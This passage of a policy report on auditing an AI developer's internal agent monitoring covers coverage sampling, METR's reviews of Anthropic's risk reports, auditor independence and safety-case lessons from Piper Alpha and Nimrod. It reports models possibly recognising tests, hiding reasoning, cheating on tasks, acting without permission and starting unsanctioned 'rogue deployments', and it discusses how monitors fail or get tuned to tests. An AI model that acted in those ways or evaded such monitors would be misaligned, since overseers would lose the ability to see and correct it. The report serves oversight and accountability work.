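A sample of 3,000 runs is too small in practice to confirm D's promise to monitor 99.9 percent of runs. If D does better than it promised and leaves only 0.05 percent unmonitored, the sample will contain 1.5 unmonitored runs on average and will contain none only 22 percent of the time. If the auditor finds even one, the upper bound on the unmonitored share rises to about 0.16 percent, and the auditor can't confirm a promise that D has kept. With 30,000 runs, the auditor would expect to find about 15 unmonitored ones, and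 the bound would be about 0.08 percent, which is low enough to confirm the promise.

If each check takes a person five minutes, 300 runs take 25 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. To cover every listed run, the auditor can instead rerun D's automated comparison of the job list with the monitor's logs. The auditor should save sampling for questions that take judgement, such as whether staff responded properly to an alarm. By the same rule, if the auditor reads 300 alarms and finds that staff handled all of them well, staff could still have mishandled up to 1 percent of the rest.

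### When the records are incomplete

This arithmetic works only if every run has an equal chance of selection. A sample from the monitor's list would be useless, because that list omits the unmonitored runs.

Anthropic had a similar problem when its scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth break-in. An AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts and overlooked the set that contained it, so a larger sample of the 141,000 would not have found it. Anthropic discovered the set in August, before METR's outside review had begun, because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

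An auditor needs an independent record to check whether a job list is complete. Suppose D's job list for April accounts for 1 million processor-hours on the computers that run its agents, but the meters on those computers recorded 1,015,000. The extra 15,000 hours may be maintenance or a clock error. But if an average run uses six minutes of processor time, they could include as many as 150,000 unlisted runs. The auditor should ask D to explain the difference before drawing any sample.

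Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Somebody who knows which runs the auditor will examine can repair the logs for those runs. D should therefore give the auditor a fixed copy of the job list and logs before the auditor chooses the sample. This doesn't help if somebody has already removed runs from both records or moved them to computers the auditor doesn't know about. Private interviews might reveal this, because the people who run the computers often know about machines missing from the inventory. At the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for employees who disclose unaccounted computing.

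### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with different access each time. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team began work on 20 August with an unredacted draft of the report. The team also saw a draft review of the report by an internal Anthropic team. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pressured the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

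Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who had accepted it would have relied on a mistake.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had managed only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power for the newer model.

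METR agreed in October 2025 that the risk of sabotage was very low but disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or leaving a bad goal unmentioned, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had since dealt with some of the others.

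The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was published in March and covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for it. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objections were that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised that it was being tested, and that the main evidence of its limited abilities was a survey of 16 employees. In its own tests, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, though the two sets of tests were not strictly comparable.

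METR admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is available only after release, when a warning would be late, and it would never be available for D's internal model.

Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR also advised the company to increase monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10 percent to nearer 100 percent. By August, one of Anthropic's main internal monitors covered a random 25 percent of certain agent runs. That is far below what METR recommended, though the two figures may not cover the same runs.

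In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. This time METR found the report's evidence inadequate. The argument relied on another staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

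Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not shown it. D should ask its assessor to judge both whether its conclusion about risk is right and whether the evidence supports it, because a company that reaches the right conclusion from bad evidence may get the next one wrong.

Three METR researchers reviewed the August report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect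 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

METR had much better access for its November work on automated research, in which it questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive internal data. But METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

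That is a respectable reason, especially if a faster race would be dangerous. The public still gets a conclusion that is better informed but harder to check. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, though it did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. D could go further and agree in advance that a regulator will receive the full text.

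Anthropic's control over publication has also varied. It could have vetoed publication of the March and October 2026 reviews. It did not, and the October review appeared without redactions, but a developer with a veto could keep a bad result from the public. For the November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. D should offer its assessor at least the same right, and should give up any veto before the assessor starts.

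D should also read the reasons behind a favourable conclusion before deciding how long to rely on it. If the assessor finds the risk is low because D's monitor works, the conclusion may hold as long as the monitor keeps working. If the risk is low only because the internal model is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, D needs a new assessment before it gives its staff a more capable model, even if the next annual audit is ten months away.

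## Keeping assessors independent and competent

D chooses its assessor, pays the fee and decides which records the assessor can see. An assessor that depends on D like this has reasons to be lenient, even if nobody at D asks for a favour. D can't easily solve this by hiring someone with no links to the industry, because few such people can judge whether a monitor for AI agents works.

### How findings soften

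Suppose an auditor charges D $1 million a year and makes a profit of $200,000. If its reports please D, it has a 90 percent chance of being rehired each year, which gives it an average of nine further audits. If its reports annoy D, the chance falls to 50 percent and the average falls to one. Pleasing D is therefore worth eight more audits on average, or $1.6 million in profit.

This matters even when the auditor is honest. Suppose it must decide whether each of 20 ambiguous gaps in D's logs counts as a failure. A reviewer with nothing at stake might count ten. One who gives D the benefit of the doubt slightly more often might count six, and could defend each of the four omissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite an argument from psychological research that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply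 involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

An assessor that takes no fee from a developer can still depend on it for access. A research group that studies unreleased models cannot continue that work if developers withdraw access.

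A shortage of assessors makes it harder to keep them independent. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records complaints from the public consultation that too few people could evaluate AI systems and that companies could capture the auditors they hired.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep assessors independent comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions.

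The system already had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

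Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half had a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
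- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system had not simply attracted less honest people.

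Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants about six months after the last audits. If readings followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

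The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. A plant could offer a well-paid auditor a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would achieve less if plants could still choose lenient auditors. The new system also did not persuade more plants to take part, as roughly 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year.

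### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. In AI, perhaps three or four firms could examine a company like D. Random assignment would still help, because D could no longer reward a lenient firm with more work. But the regulator could hardly ban one of so few firms for bad work, so the firms would have less fear of being banned. The same few firms would also see the secrets of both D and its competitors.

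Rechecks carry over well to anything a second team can count. Suppose an auditor reads 300 alarms from D's monitor and wrongly approves how staff handled 15 of them. If a second team rereads a random 60 of the 300, it has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. This would cost far less than a second audit.

They carry over badly to judgments about a model's goals. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest teams could reach different conclusions about D's internal model because, as Cotra finds, the field lacks settled methods. If their pay depended on agreement, as it did in Gujarat's second year, each team would have a reason to guess what the other would write. A regulator should tie pay to accuracy only where there is a right answer, and publish disagreements on everything else.

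Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, so truthful audits gave plants a reason to clean up. A $1 million fine would give D much less reason to change.

### What happened when the law required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers can use such a tool only if it has been audited for bias within the past year, the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection told a council hearing (Mayuga, 2025). Employers must also publish information about the audit.

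The auditor compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it recommends 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and keep using the tool, unless other laws against discrimination prohibit it.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check of 391 employers, of which only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so employers that did not post these were not necessarily breaking it. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not cover them.

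The city did little to find out which. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city relied heavily on complaints, but most of the state's test calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

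The city's rules barred auditors with a financial interest in the tool or its maker. The larger weaknesses were that employers could exempt themselves and that officials rarely checked compliance.

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids the first weakness. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor must not sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A platform whose report is not fully positive has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

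The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms. Many of the Act's duties are vague, such as the duty to take "effective" measures against risks, and auditors worked partly from benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where readers probably most wanted an independent view. The overall verdict is also crude, because a single negative finding makes it negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same verdict as one that fails 20.

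D's first Illinois audit could have a similar problem, since the auditor will measure D largely against promises that D wrote.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI.

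METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring.

METR also published the terms of the work, which were better than in earlier reviews. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account, and the other terms reflect this.

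A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. Suppose ten companies join on such terms, four have serious problems, and two of those four leave. Readers would see serious problems at two of eight companies, or 25 percent, when the true share was 40 percent.

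The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without notice.

METR made further concessions that no contract required. It said that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but they all favour the companies, as the auditor's four omissions at D did.

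METR stands by its conclusions, and it has been open about the terms, so readers can adjust for them. The pressure was towards a milder report, which makes the alarming part of the conclusion more credible than it would be from a critic of the industry. The reassuring finding that the agents could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust deserves more caution.

D should give up the right to end an assessment silently, though it would still be free to end one early. Its contract could let the assessor announce that the work ended early, who ended it and what was unfinished.

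### What assessors are asking for

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about assessors who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to have:

- *Independence.* Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and pay nothing that depends on the findings.
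- *Several viewpoints.* A company brings in more than one organisation and lets them disclose where they disagree.
- *Openness.* Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Companies have a limited time to redact, and only for reasons such as security or privacy.
- *Protection.* Companies do not retaliate with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on funding even after an unflattering result.
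- *Access.* Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar work would see, apart from some data about customers and other outsiders.

The silent exit in METR's pilot would be hard to reconcile with the condition on openness.

In October Anthropic moved closer to meeting these conditions. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture may not meet the letter's condition on independence, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude.

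Assessors who work inside a company learn more, but they spend their days with the people whose work they judge. In Gujarat, the college engineers who rechecked plants never audited those plants themselves. D could use both arrangements, with one team inside the company and another that only rechecks a sample of the first team's findings.

Independent assessors may still fail to ask useful questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites Local Law 144 as an example of a law that seems too narrow to have changed what employers do.

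These warnings imply three conditions for a useful assessment of D. It must cover the ways D's agents could do the most damage. It must consider people outside D, such as the staff and customers of the Rotterdam warehouse. And a bad result must have consequences for D, because otherwise D could use the assessment mainly as a defence when something goes wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

There are several ways to make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess, and each leaves a different problem.

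| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Keeps out unqualified firms | The company still chooses and pays |
| Pooled funding | Separates the fee from the company under review | Someone must still choose the assessor |
| Assignment by a regulator | Stops companies from shopping for a lenient assessor | Few firms to assign, and a regulator may be under pressure too |
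| Liability for auditors | Makes careless approval expensive | Losses could exceed anything an auditor could pay |
| Government assessors | Removes the commercial client | Politics, small budgets and official secrecy |

Accreditation deals mainly with competence. The White House accord does not specify who may audit, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring it. Gujarat's auditors were certified but still filed false reports under the old system. An accreditor for AI would need to recheck audits as well as check auditors' qualifications.

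Pooled funding and assignment work best together. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to companies. This resembles the system that worked in Gujarat. But the fees would be opt-in, so a careless developer might stay out unless the law or its customers gave it a reason to join.

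A compulsory levy would be affordable. At 0.05 percent of revenue, D would pay $1 million a year, about the estimated price of an audit at the second of the four assurance levels. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $25 million, and the surplus could fund rechecks across the industry.

The companies should not run the fund themselves, because they could cut the budget of an assessor they disliked. Competitors that pool money may also face antitrust problems. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independent manager, as the AI Safety Fund had at first. It would also require assessors to have a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems and good security of their own. Security matters because an assessor with copies of D's logs and test results would be an attractive target for thieves.

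Liability would give auditors a reason to be strict even when the client pays them. NTIA suggested in 2024 that independent evaluation might require holding auditors liable and protecting researchers from liability. Full liability could deter auditors from taking the work. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault the auditor missed leads to $1 billion in damage, the expected cost is $1 million, which equals the auditor's whole fee. A law could instead make auditors liable only for careless work, up to a limit they can insure. They would then be liable for failing to compare D's job list with its logs, but not for failing to foresee a new kind of attack.

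### Government assessors

A government assessor has no client to lose and can protect secrets by law. The UK's AI Security Institute showed how useful one can be when it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted without permission on the live internet. The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

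The account comes from two anonymous former officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. The accounts differ in detail, but both describe closer White House control.

Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

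The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Nothing in the story shows that anyone altered a finding. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is still doing rigorous work, and a developer could pass its tests without the public learning what they covered.

Congress may find it hard to protect the centre's independence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced how independent federal agencies can be. The clearinghouse it proposes would also be a federal body, so whoever controlled it could put pressure on how auditors are assigned. Assigning them by a public random draw would leave less room for this than letting officials choose. A legal deadline for publishing test results, with reasons for any redactions, would at least make any failure to publish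 obvious.

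## Serving operational safety and regulators with the same evidence

D's engineers need to know within minutes if a monitor stops working. A regulator needs a record that will still make sense in two years, when the people who wrote it may have left. Both can rely on the same logs, but they need separate documents. D has to decide how to prepare each document from the logs and who will check it against them.

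### One fault, from the log to the public

Suppose D's agents complete about 333,000 runs on Tuesday 15 June 2027, a normal number for one day. At 14:00 an update to the scheduling software starts sending some jobs to servers that don't have the monitor installed. These servers don't keep transcripts, so D cannot score the runs later. An hourly comparison of the job list with the monitor's logs raises an alarm at 15:00, and an engineer corrects the routing at 15:10. By then 1,300 runs have gone unmonitored.

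| Step | What it contains about the fault | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily log | 1,300 jobs with no monitor score | The facts, run by run | Nothing yet, but nobody can read 333,000 entries |
| Engineer's alarm | "Coverage was 92 percent in the past hour" | Urgency, and a person who has to act | Faults too small to trigger it |
| Board's indicator | 99.94 percent of June's runs, against a threshold of 99.9 | A limit, and a consequence for crossing it | The fault itself, which disappears in the average |
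| Regulator's summary | The quarter's figure and a sentence on the fault | An estimate of the risk, and a reader outside D | The records needed to check it |
| Auditor's test | The same 1,300 runs, recounted from D's records | Independence, and a view of how staff responded | Months of time |
| Public sentence | "In June our monitor scored 99.94 percent of internal agent runs within 24 hours" | A claim that anyone can hold D to | The cause, and what the agents could have done |

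On the other days of June, D missed about 0.05 percent of runs, which brings the month's total to about 6,100 out of 10 million. The board sees a good figure, but the average doesn't show which runs D missed. The fault hardly matters if the 1,300 agents were summarising papers, but if they were all editing training code, the board should hear about it even though D crossed no threshold. D could fix this by reporting the largest single gap beside the average, with a note on what those agents were able to change.

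D should calculate every later figure from the log and save the calculation, so that an auditor can trace the 99.94 percent back to the 1,300 runs. If staff copy figures by hand into a board paper and then into a state form, the versions will eventually differ.

The legal work can also improve operations. D's engineers had to define "monitored" before D could publish a promise about it, and an audit may find servers they had forgotten. The two purposes still conflict in several ways.

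### How long a failure goes unnoticed

If a control fails at a random moment between two checks, it is as likely to fail early in the interval as late. On average the failure goes unnoticed for half the interval. At D's volume, a monitor that stopped completely would miss this many runs before anyone noticed:

| Frequency of checks | Average delay | Unmonitored runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 61 million |
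| Every three months | 6.5 weeks | 15 million |
| Monthly | 15 days | 5 million |
| Daily | 12 hours | 170,000 |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 7,000 |

These figures assume that the next check always finds the fault. If a daily check finds it only four times out of five, the average delay rises to 18 hours and the number of runs to 250,000. Failures are also not really random. The fault in June came from a software update, so D should check the monitor after every update as well as on a schedule.

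The legal requirements fall in the slower rows of this table. Illinois will require an audit once a year, and California expects summaries of internal risk every three months. Developers move much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by November it had reached GPT-6 and was offering a version for the life sciences, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. An audit finished in February would have covered none of the later models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May to meet its legal duties, allows the company to skip a six-monthly update of a model report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

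Safety frameworks go out of date too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

D can have software check the countable parts of its controls every hour and keep the yearly audit for matters of judgement. But the auditor needs a fixed version of the controls to assess, and D keeps changing them. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, an account of a meeting of about 30 senior practitioners from hazardous industries, calls version control the remaining obstacle to safety documents that update themselves. D could save a dated copy of its evidence each month, and the auditor could assess one of them. Frequent checks will not show whether D's estimate of catastrophic risk still holds,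 however, because no software can recalculate that overnight.

### Writing things down

An engineer's most useful note about the monitor might be "It can't read this type of file, and we have known since January." The next engineer on duty needs to know this. But D's lawyers may discourage staff from writing it down, as lawyers often do after data breaches, or have them send it through the legal department so that D can claim it is confidential legal advice. Either way, D's own engineers and auditors could lose the information too.

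D would do better to keep facts and legal advice apart. The ordinary record would contain times, counts, causes and repairs, and anyone at D who works on the control could read it. Lawyers would write their opinions in a separate record. A record of a fault that D found in January and repaired in February may even help D in court, since it shows reasonable care.

However, a record showing that D found a fault in January and ignored it will hurt D, and every large company has some records like this. If D's staff find 200 weaknesses in a year and repair 120, the records will list 80 dangers that D knew about and left in place. This tempts D to look for fewer weaknesses. Protecting near-miss reports, as aviation does, would reduce the temptation, but it would only protect D from fines unless lawmakers also limited the use of these reports in private lawsuits. Victims could fairly object to such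 a limit.

A company can also commit in advance to disclosing problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports from the previous six months. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for publication, and that an internal safety group decides when staff disagree. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress an incident, but the company still makes the final decision, and outsiders do not know how many proposals it has rejected.

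### Details that help attackers

D has to show reviewers its monitor's blind spots without revealing them to attackers. The British nuclear site Sellafield presents its safety evidence at three levels of depth for three audiences, according to Hazards Forum. D could do the same by giving the public the detection rate and the date of the last repair, giving the regulator the causes of failure as well, and letting reviewers see the planted actions at D's offices.

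Under this arrangement, a reader of one version cannot tell whether the more detailed version below supports it. D should therefore extract each shorter version from the longer one and have its auditor confirm that the extract omits nothing important.

Secrecy can also be temporary. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. D could publish the causes of a monitoring failure once it had repaired them, which would let other developers look for the same weakness. This works well for a fault that D can fully repair, such as a monitor's inability to read a certain file type. If D can only reduce a weakness, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, it may have to keep some of the details private for years.

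### Figures that become targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People have since applied the idea to targets in general. Suppose D's only promise to the public is 99.9 percent coverage, and actual coverage is 99.6 percent. The head of monitoring switches to a smaller, faster monitor. Coverage rises to 99.95 percent, but the share of bad transcripts that the monitor detects falls from 86 to 70 percent.

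| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| Detection rate | 86% | 70% |
| Bad runs caught, out of 1,000 | 857 | 700 |

The published figure has improved, and D now misses more than twice as many bad runs. Nobody needed to cheat for this to happen.

Reporting both figures would expose the switch, because an easy way to raise one usually lowers the other. But D's staff can also tune the monitor to the planted transcripts that measure detection, especially if the same ones are reused every quarter. Using new transcripts each time would prevent this, but D could not then tell whether a lower score meant a worse monitor or a harder test. A compromise is to keep half of the transcripts and replace the other half each quarter. If the score rises on the old half but stays flat on the new half, the monitor has probably been tuned to the old transcripts.

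Some figures should not have a target. The practitioners at the Hazards Forum meeting pointed to aviation, where more reports of near misses alongside fewer serious accidents can be a good sign. Fewer reports may only mean that fewer people are looking. If a regulator treated a rise in D's alarms as bad news, D could easily reduce them by making the monitor less sensitive.

### The same facts in several forms

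After the break-in in Rotterdam, D had to report similar facts to four authorities that used different definitions. Suppose each form has 30 entries and staff make a mistake in 1 percent of them. If they fill in the four forms separately, there is a 70 percent chance of at least one mistake, and the forms may contradict each other. If they fill in one record and generate all four forms from it, the chance falls to 26 percent. But a mistake in the shared record would reach all four authorities, so a second person should check the record before the forms are generated.

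OpenAI handles incidents in roughly this way. Its response plan uses broad definitions of a safety incident, "optimized for operational decision-making" (OpenAI). Staff investigate and repair first, then analyse which laws require a report. This order is sensible because an engineer should not have to work out whether an event is a "critical safety incident" before stopping a model. D only has to start the legal analysis early enough to meet a 72-hour deadline.

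OpenAI also uses one public document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. According to the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages risk in practice and includes measures that go beyond the law.

Keeping the two documents separate lets safety staff revise the operational one as models change, without negotiating every edit with lawyers. But it may also leave the firmest promises in a document the regulator can't enforce. The Midas Project's complaint in February rested on a promise in the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI could argue that departing from that document no longer violates the framework SB 53 requires it to follow, though the ban on false statements would still apply. The legal document is also less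 definite. It says that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, and it describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory.

Regulators cause part of the duplication, and they could reduce it by agreeing on a common set of facts. They would probably struggle to agree on more, because California relies mainly on publication and Europe on confidential reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that emerging safety practices at AI companies often do not fit established ways of managing risk, and warned that separate efforts to improve them could duplicate work and cause confusion. If regulators adopted a common form too early, they might keep asking the wrong questions for years.

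Other regulators have simplified their guidance. In June 2026 Britain's nuclear regulator replaced two guides to safety cases with one so that its inspectors could concentrate on the larger risks, according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

Hazardous industries have tried for decades to make one document serve both the people who run a system and the officials who supervise it. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform's written permit system should have prevented this, but staff did not follow it properly.

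Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator write a safety case for its own platform and submit it to the regulator. Britain made this compulsory in 1992. Earlier rules had mostly prescribed particular equipment, but operators now had to find the major hazards themselves and argue that they had controlled them. It is hard to establish how many accidents this prevented, because companies also improved their equipment and training over the same years.

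Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one, according to Hazards Forum. Companies write them at that length to satisfy the regulator, and are reluctant to revise them because a revision can reopen questions the regulator had settled. The meeting's participants thought that demonstrating safety had started to become separate from achieving it, though they did not want less regulation.

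The clearest case of that drift is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

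Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes how the Nimrod safety case failed. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base took part, and very few knew the document existed. When officials signed it off during a slide presentation, about 40 percent of the risks in it were still open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

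The people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". The review also found that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. An AI developer could similarly assume that its models are safe because none has caused a catastrophe so far.

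Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly, but to rename them "risk cases", because he thought the people writing them should look for danger rather than set out to prove safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the risk and written in-house. His evidence comes mainly from one accident and from military practice, but Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses said auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

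Six conditions separated a useful safety case from a ritual one, and D can check each of them.

| Condition | What happened without it | Check at D |
|---|---|---|
| The people who run the system help to write the case | Nimrod crews had no part in theirs | The engineer on duty can find and explain the pages on the monitor |
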